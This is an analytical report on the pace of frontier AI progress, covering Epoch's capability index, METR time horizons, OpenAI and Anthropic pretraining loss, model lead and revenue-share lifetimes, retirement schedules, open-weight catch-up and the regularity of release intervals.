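Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a given date, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, and scored each mainly on how well it predicted the next six months. The test covered ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML.

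ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

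More frequent releases can make progress look faster on a chart of record scores. To check for this, Epoch also drew straight lines between successive record-holders and compared the values day by day, and it still found the acceleration.

Epoch has also estimated that the pace of improvement at the frontier "nearly doubled" in 2024. Matheus Popst, who quoted that estimate on the AI Alignment Forum, suspects that the speed-up is temporary because companies were scaling up new and expensive training methods from a very low base, and such fast growth cannot last. Popst adds that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much.

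In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist finds the 2024 break in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had a similar break in late 2025. Epoch's snapshot fits this account. Anthropic's flagships gained 6.4 points per six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.1, and 9.9 from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5. The blogger suspects that Anthropic began large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a rival view, that AI help with research explains most of the company's recent speed-up.

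Ivanov's November 2026 post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives Epoch's recent figure for the whole frontier as 16.6 points a year, or 8.3 per six months. That is higher than the 6.1-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A frontier trend follows whichever company holds the record, so it includes Anthropic's faster gains as well as OpenAI's.

#### What the benchmarks leave out

The measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused their training on. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so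 it could easily have missed an acceleration. Some of the rise in ECI may still come from training aimed at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

Contamination, where benchmark questions or very similar text end up in a model's training data, can also raise scores. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to score better on questions whose wording is common in training text, so familiarity can help even if no question has leaked. Keeping questions private, as with the private set of FrontierMath problems in Epoch's data, prevents leaks but does not stop a company from training on similar problems.

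Contamination and training aimed at benchmarks are a bigger problem for choosing a model with ECI than for measuring a trend with it, because they distort a trend only if their effect on scores changes over time.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

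Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page describes the procedure. METR has people complete the tasks and records how long they take. Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length.

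GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on METR's results of 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. Those two points determine the curve:

β = ln 4 / log₂(137/25) = 0.56.

The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. So a model with a horizon of about two hours still often fails at shorter tasks and completes some much longer ones.

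#### The doubling time

METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed the frontier time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Most later estimates are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its task set in January 2026, and a forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the revised estimates as a doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold a year.

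METR updated its time horizon plot again on 20 November 2026. The previous plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new plot shows a doubling time of 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Much of the difference between seven months and 3.6 comes from the starting date, because a line that begins in 2019 averages in several slower years.

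The horizon also shows how much a whole generation adds. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. That is 5.2 doublings over the 1,006 days between the models, or one every 195 days. It calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, which is 4.6 doublings over 877 days, or one every 189 days.

Assuming a 40-hour working week, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 17 times GPT-5's, which is 4.1 doublings in 392 days, or one every 95 days. Each new whole-numbered GPT model has added between four and a little over five doublings, while the time between these releases has fallen from nearly three years to about one. The estimate for the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 is rough, because Astra's figure is rounded and METR changed its tasks after testing GPT-5.

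#### When models outrun the tasks

Tasks that take a person days are expensive to time, so METR has few of them. Its January 2026 set included 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Adding long tasks still lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

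The improvement did not last. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called the benchmark nearly saturated and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so the central estimate implies a 2.4-fold gain in 73 days, but the interval for Opus 4.6 allows for anything from almost no gain to a thirteenfold one.

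In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. At that point, METR could use the horizon to confirm that progress had not slowed much, but could hardly use it to detect a speed-up.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which includes a new combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and results on the open-ended tasks were weaker. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure is therefore best read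 as a result about tasks with checkable answers, mainly software, rather than about a week of any professional's work.

### Pretraining loss

A base model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss on a passage of *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L, and a perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Loss has no maximum score for models to bunch up against, although it cannot reach zero on text that is partly unpredictable.

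Companies usually keep these figures secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports them for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that training a predictor on a very large body of text produces the intelligence that most other AI techniques harness. If so, better prediction should be a good guide to progress. He also proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards.

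OpenAI computes the loss on its own private code, which limits contamination because the code is not on the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "a very good held out", meaning a good test on material the model has not seen in training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at between 0.68 and 0.70.

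#### Seven times faster than what?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the figures, leaving out an even stronger internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how the analyst fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

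The "seven times faster" ratio is high partly because it compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's base models had almost stopped improving on this measure. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, slightly less than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception.

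In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the data as evidence that pre-training still has room to improve. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. If so, two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity paid off within a few months, and the 2026 rate should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki, however, thinks a new run of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

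Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. On 4 December the company's chief science officer published its loss curve, and METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies test on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

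#### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objects to using it as a limit on AI development mainly because it misses reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on ECI but almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights two more problems that Anthropic sees with a limit on pre-training. Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

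OpenAI's models support the main objection. Lorica noted that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Pretraining loss therefore does not reflect the 22-point gain, which is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Companies might also find ways to game a limit on loss. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Gaming is more of a concern for regulation than for the historical record, since OpenAI had little reason to distort its loss before anyone proposed a limit.

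Technical doubts about OpenAI's curve remain. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for it. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay flat while the model improves. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned testing on code, because recent training has concentrated on it. Ivanov found that this probably matters little, since perplexity on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly across 19 open-weight reasoning models.

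Ivanov also estimated how much of the rise in ECI comes from outside pre-training. He predicted each model's ECI from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Roughly half the yearly gain in open-weight models therefore came without better text prediction. The share must have been much higher for OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, since its models' loss hardly changed.

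This division may explain why ECI and MCI show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens to improve their answers. Most benchmarks let a model write at length, so scores can rise through better use of tokens even if the base model does not improve. This is a hypothesis, and METR's notes get less review than its full reports. If it holds, faster gains from pre-training could have offset slower gains from reasoning, leaving the total unchanged.

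### The gain in six months

The table converts the main estimates to six-month changes. It gives the ECI gain in points, the growth in time horizon as a multiple, and the fall in loss as an absolute amount.

| Yardstick | Period | Change per six months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | +1.6 points |
| ECI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (August 2025) | +8.8 points |
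| ECI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | +6.1 points |
| Time horizon | 2019 to 2025, doubling every 7 months | × 1.8 |
| Time horizon | Plot before November 2026, doubling every 4 months | × 2.8 |
| Time horizon | November 2026 update, doubling every 3.6 months | × 3.2 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | 2022 to February 2026 | −0.011 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | After February 2026 | −0.078 |

None of the three measures shows a constant gain over the period since GPT-4. ECI comes closest if the series starts in mid-2024, because its rate then stays between about six and nine points. The jump in that rate from 1.6 points to 8.8 is large even allowing for the uncertainty of several points in GPT-4's score, and it fits Epoch's finding that reasoning models changed the slope.

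A more direct test is to compare the best available models at six-month intervals, excluding OpenAI's Pro variants. The best model was o3 on 9 June 2025, at 147.1, Gemini 3 Pro six months later, at 153.4, and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, at 161.0. The gains were 6.3 and 7.6 points, and the difference between the two gains is well within the error. Each model came from a different company. A customer who stayed with OpenAI gained nothing on this scale from GPT-5.1, then gained 3.9 points within a month.

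Because the time horizon grows multiplicatively, a constant six-month gain would mean multiplying it by the same factor each time rather than adding the same number of hours. That factor has risen from 1.8 to about 3, mostly because progress has been faster since 2024. The latest rise, from 2.8 to 3.2, is too small to count as further acceleration, given the uncertainty in the estimates for recent models and the change in tasks.

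The six-month claim, interpreted to mean that frontier models improve by a fixed amount every half-year, is therefore a fair approximation for benchmark performance since mid-2024. It fits the industry's best model better than it fits any one company's products, and it doesn't predict how many releases the gain will take. For example, OpenAI's models gained 8.6 points across four flagship releases in the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

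## How long a model stays current

Another way to measure the cycle is by how long a model stays current after its release, which avoids having to decide which names count as new versions. A model can stop being current when a rival beats its score, buyers move their spending, an open-weight model matches it, or its developer switches it off. The typical times from release to these events range from about seven weeks to sixteen months.

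### Time in the lead

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. No model since has led for 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest with 98, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The gains at each change of lead have also become smaller, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

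Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of lead. The table lists the leaders from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. When two models beat the record on the same day, it includes only the higher-scoring one. OpenAI's Pro models use more computation per answer than the standard models with the same version number.

| New leader | Date | ECI (90% interval) | Gain over previous leader | Days in the lead |
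|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 (147.3–156.3) | – | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 (147.4–157.3) | 0.48 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 (150.9–160.4) | 2.95 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 (152.2–161.4) | 1.29 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 (153.8–164.1) | 1.13 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 (155.4–165.5) | 2.06 | 49 |
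| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 (158.4–170.3) | 3.38 | Still leading in June |

Each time the lead changes, the new leader's uncertainty interval overlaps the old one's. If a change counts only when the bottom of the new model's interval is above the old leader's score, Gemini 3 Pro replaces GPT-5 after 103 days, GPT-5.3 Codex follows after another 79, and GPT-5.5 Pro after another 77. This reduces the number of changes from six to three and doubles the average lead from 43 days to 86. The rule is crude because models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads "moderately".

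Refitting the index can also add or remove a leader. In Epoch AI's other snapshot, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher score and takes the lead on 19 February 2026, so GPT-5.3 Codex leads for 14 days instead of 28, and Gemini leads for the next 14.

A change in the leading model is also a poor guide to when a customer should change supplier. In the table, OpenAI's models led for 236 of the 259 days before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and most of the changes were from one OpenAI model to another.

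### Share of revenue

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly buyers respond to new models, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. Buyers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one string of text in their software.

The researchers rebuilt the sales history from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. They multiplied each version's input and output tokens by their list prices to get its revenue, then divided that by the week's revenue from all paid versions. They measured the decline from a version's fourth week on the platform because buyers need time to adopt a new model. They followed 176 versions with at least 26 weeks of data. Of these, 62 were frontier versions, meaning they ranked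 in the top tenth of available versions by capability when they arrived.

The median frontier version lost half of its week-four revenue share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. A year later it had about 4% left. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a constant rate of decline of 0.070 log points a week, which gives

share after *w* weeks = starting share × e^(−0.070w).

The half-life is then ln 2 / 0.070, or about ten weeks, slightly shorter than on the median path. The median for all 176 versions was thirteen weeks, so frontier models do not keep their share longer than ordinary ones.

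#### Where the lost share goes

A model's weights do not wear out, so the loss must come mainly from better alternatives. The loss is hard to tie to particular releases because comparable rivals arrive almost constantly. Each of four flagships the researchers examined faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of similar or higher capability over its life. An incumbent's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, and by almost as much, 0.24, in the rare months without one.

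Zhang and colleagues looked at which models gained the share that others lost. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices kept a constant appeal, so any fall in that group's combined share measures how much the alternatives improved. By this accounting, newer versions from rival companies took 84% of the share a frontier version lost in its first year. The company's own newer versions took 10–14%, or about a third if buyers are assumed to prefer staying with the same developer. Price changes explained almost none of the loss.

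The four-fifths figure is less certain than the decline itself. It is based on 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year, and its 95% interval is 63–112% (a share can exceed 100% if the version's own appeal rises). Defining the frontier by each week's new arrivals lowers the estimate to 68%, and using a comparison group at least a year old lowers it to 53%.

Individual models can also differ sharply from the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older model had only about a quarter of that share left. Competitors also released comparable models in those weeks.

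#### What a falling share means

A model version can lose most of its market share and still keep most of its revenue if the market grows fast enough. The 28 versions lost about 91% of their share between their fourth week and the end of their first year, but total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. A version with 9% of its old share in a market twelve times as large earns 0.09 × 12, or about 1.1 times its old revenue. Measured directly, the median version's revenue fell by 8%. But OpenRouter's paid revenue has grown faster than that of the largest developers. At those developers' growth rates, revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

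The speed also depends heavily on what buyers use the model for. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a frontier version's share of tokens declined for each kind of use.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
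| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decline |

Programming accounts for half of the classified tokens, so the overall figure largely reflects programming use. In translation, versions more than a year old handled 12% of the tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2% in programming. Translation customers were still adopting a typical version for most of its first year, which hides any later decline.

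The twelve-week figure is good evidence about software developers who can switch models easily but weak evidence about everyone else, because OpenRouter's customers are among the buyers most able to switch. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test each replacement. They also exclude consumer products such as ChatGPT, where older versions may lose use even faster because the default model usually changes on release day.

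A developer's lead in capability lasts longer than any one version's share of revenue. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put a developer further ahead, the extra lead shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. The estimated rate of decline is uncertain, but it is several times slower than the loss of revenue share.

### Retirement

Developers keep versions available long after most buyers have moved on. Zhang and colleagues collected the retirement schedules of 141 dated text models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The median model stayed in service for 16 months, an estimate that accounts for models still on sale. The medians by company were 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google, although Google's page omits models it retired before November 2025. Microsoft's cloud service schedules most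 generally available versions for retirement 18 months after launch.

The final retirement notice came a median of eleven months after release. By then the typical version's revenue share had fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. The eleven-month figure comes from only 46 versions, so customers cannot count on five months' notice, which is the gap between the median times to final notice and to retirement.

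Some models are withdrawn or replaced much sooner. Google ran the Gemini 3 Pro preview for only about four months, and Carbon is due to replace Gemini 4 Argon 63 days after Argon became generally available. A customer who needs a particular version for a year should check that version's retirement date rather than rely on the median.

### Catch-up by open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

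The four-month figure comes from a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the benchmark data. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grows to six months. The six-month figure fits the frontier's recent pace better, because at 16.6 points a year, a gap of 8 points takes 5.8 months to cover.

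How long a model appears to stay current also depends on the index used. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). On the ECI, it scored 152.7, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed about seven months (210 days) earlier.

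Public benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* records when a closed model and an open model first reached each score on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. One likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train more directly for public tests. However, the gap on private benchmarks may be overstated, because outside hosts sometimes run open models badly and some closed models may have had access to the private questions.

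Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that catch-up time has halved with each era of AI. They find that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, which they treat as the start of the AI agent era. Only the fall to 4.8 months is close to a halving. Their method measures the time taken to match the first leading model of each era, while the other estimates track the moving frontier, so an open model can catch the first model of an era quickly and still be far behind the latest one.

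The newest estimates, published in September and October 2026, are closer to seven months than four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October). Each estimate covers one skill, so they do not prove that the general lag has grown since May.

A model that runs on a home computer has to be much smaller. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also predates the large gains in agentic work since late 2025, which may have lengthened or shortened the lag.

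### Which measure suits which decision

These times differ so much because each ends with a different event. A lead ends as soon as any company scores slightly higher. Revenue shifts to a new model more slowly because buyers have to test it and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers complete half of that adjustment in about five and a half weeks. Catching up takes months because another developer has to reproduce the capability, and running it on a home computer also requires making the model smaller. Retirement comes last because a developer can keep serving the few remaining customers for as long as it chooses.

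| Measure | Typical time | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on the ECI | About 7 weeks | How often to compare the best available models |
| Half of revenue share lost | About 12 weeks after the first month | How quickly a developer must earn back a version's cost |
| Open-weight catch-up | 4 to 10 months | How long a capability stays exclusive to closed models |
| Catch-up on a gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months (August 2025) | When users can run a capability privately |
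| Retirement notice | About 11 months | When to start planning a replacement |
| Shutdown | About 16 months | How long software or a study can depend on one version |

Only the catch-up times are close to six months, and they measure how long it takes to copy a capability rather than how often companies release new models.

Because a version loses share early, its developer has to earn revenue quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version with a 60% profit margin must reach annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within a month of launch to pay for itself. A version that cost $100 million to develop would need annualised revenue of about $260–310 million. Developers can accept less in practice, because some of what they spend on one version also improves the next.

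An evaluator who needs six months to study a model can usually expect it to remain available for that time. But by the end of the study, another model will probably have taken the lead, and most OpenRouter spending on the studied model will have moved elsewhere. The results will still matter to customers who switch models slowly, such as companies with long testing procedures.

If a rule relies on developers controlling access, the most important measure for a regulator is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In cybersecurity, the October estimate implies that such a rule could limit access for about six or seven months before an open-weight model reached the same level.

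## Judging whether the release interval is stable

Anthropic released a new Claude Opus every 70 days on average between May 2025 and September 2026. Planning around that average also requires knowing how much individual intervals vary and whether the average is changing. The seven intervals in this period show that Opus releases were fairly regular, but they are too few to show whether Anthropic is speeding up. A forecast therefore also has to consider why releases come as often as they do.

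### How regular the intervals are

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a value and the average. To calculate it, take each interval's difference from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of intervals, and take the square root. Dividing the result by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which makes it possible to compare a series of short intervals with a series of long ones. For the Opus intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days:

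- mean: 488 / 7 = 69.7 days
- standard deviation: √(2,767 / 6) = 21.5 days
- coefficient of variation: 21.5 / 69.7 = 0.31

The coefficient would be near 0 for a company that kept to a fixed schedule and about 1 if releases were random, meaning that a release was equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. Seven random intervals would be as even as these by luck only about once in 450 tries.

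The mean is also far below six months. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 50 to 90 days. The next single interval is much harder to predict, because individual releases vary more than their average does. With a multiplier of 2.45 for seven observations, the 95% range for the next interval is

69.7 ± 2.45 × 21.5 × √(1 + 1/7),

or 14 to 126 days. Both ranges assume that the intervals are independent and follow a bell curve with a fixed mean, which is impossible to confirm from seven values.

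OpenAI's six intervals from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra are slightly less even, with a coefficient of 0.38. By the same formula, the next interval could be anywhere from almost zero to 134 days. Google's six intervals from Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon have a coefficient of 0.58, and releases arriving at random would produce intervals at least that even about 12% of the time. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore plan on a new flagship within about four and a half months, though not on a particular date. Google's release record isn't regular enough for its customers to do the same.

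### Whether the intervals are getting shorter

The simplest test for a trend is to fit a straight line through the intervals in order and check whether its slope could be due to chance. For Opus, the line falls by 6.6 days with each release. The slope's standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is 3.3 days, so the t-value (the slope divided by its standard error) is −1.97.

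With seven intervals, a trend is significant at the usual 5% level only if its t-value is above 2.57 or below −2.57. If there were no trend, a slope at least this steep, in either direction, would still turn up about 11% of the time. The data are compatible with intervals shrinking by up to 15 days per release or growing by up to 2 days.

| Series | Intervals | Mean (days) | Coefficient of variation | Change per release (days) | t-value | Needed for 5% test |
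|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 | 7 | 69.7 | 0.31 | −6.6 | −1.97 | 2.57 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 65.3 | 0.38 | −2.1 | −0.31 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 105.8 | 0.60 | −13.9 | −4.05 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 172.5 | 0.58 | +4.4 | +0.16 | 2.78 |

The line fitted to the Opus intervals predicts an eighth interval of about 43 days. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic had not replaced Opus 5.5 by 5 December 2026, 74 days after its release. Even if a successor had come out that day, the slope would flatten to −4.0 days per release and the t-value would shrink in size to −1.4. A straight line can't be the long-run pattern in any case, because the original line predicts a negative length for the fifteenth interval.

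OpenAI's longer series, which starts at GPT-4, passes the test easily, but a steady decline describes it poorly. A test for a break compares the intervals before some date with those after it. In this series, the first four intervals are also the four longest, which would have a 1 in 495 chance of happening if the order were random.

That figure overstates the evidence for a break, because anyone who looks for one after seeing the data can choose among several places to put it. Allowing a break in either direction, anywhere that leaves at least four intervals on each side, raises the chance to at most 1.5%. The break is still statistically significant after this correction, and the intervals after it show no visible trend (t = −0.5). Two flat averages, 179 days before the break and 69 after it, also fit the data better than the sloping line, with about a quarter less squared error.

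Some of the break may come from mixing product lines, since OpenAI alternated between GPT models and o-series reasoning models in early 2025. However, the intervals stayed short after GPT-5, when the series contains only one product line.

The same test on Opus gives a weaker result. The last three intervals are the three shortest, which would happen by chance up to 11% of the time if the test allows a break at either of two places. Anthropic may have sped up in spring 2026, or it may have had one slow release in November 2025 followed by a few quick ones.

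### New versions from an old base model

The drop in OpenAI's intervals is consistent with Benjamin Mann's explanation that a shift towards post-training sped up releases. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the same shift in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. He compared the resulting updates to software patches and said companies release variants every week or two.

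Pre-training a new base model takes much longer than post-training an existing one. It occupies a large share of a company's best chips for months, and the company also needs those chips to serve customers and test ideas. A bigger base model may also have to wait for a new data centre. Post-training needs less computing power for each attempt, and several teams can work on the same base model at once.

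A stable interval between versions is poor evidence that base models are arriving on time. Suppose a company finishes one new base model a year and releases a post-trained update every two months between base models. Customers see six versions a year, about 61 days apart. If the next base model is four months late, the company can fill the gap with two more updates, and the delay would not appear in the release record. The updates would probably add less and less as the easier improvements to the old base ran out.

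The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold by moving computing power from other uses. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double, and after that the amount used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. METR's November 2026 update still showed time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, so that measure did not yet show a slowdown. If progress does slow, the gains per release may shrink before the intervals between releases lengthen.

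### Competition and launch dates

Companies also have commercial reasons to release often. Business leaders told Axios (*AI's endless game of thrones*) that their IT teams avoid long commitments to one model so they can switch providers. Since a typical frontier version loses most of its revenue share on OpenRouter within a few months, a developer that waits six months between versions spends much of that time selling an outdated one. A new model can win buyers back quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and then passed OpenAI in sales on OpenRouter, according to 蕃新聞's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026).

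Some developers outdo their own flagship models within weeks. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 outperformed a model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

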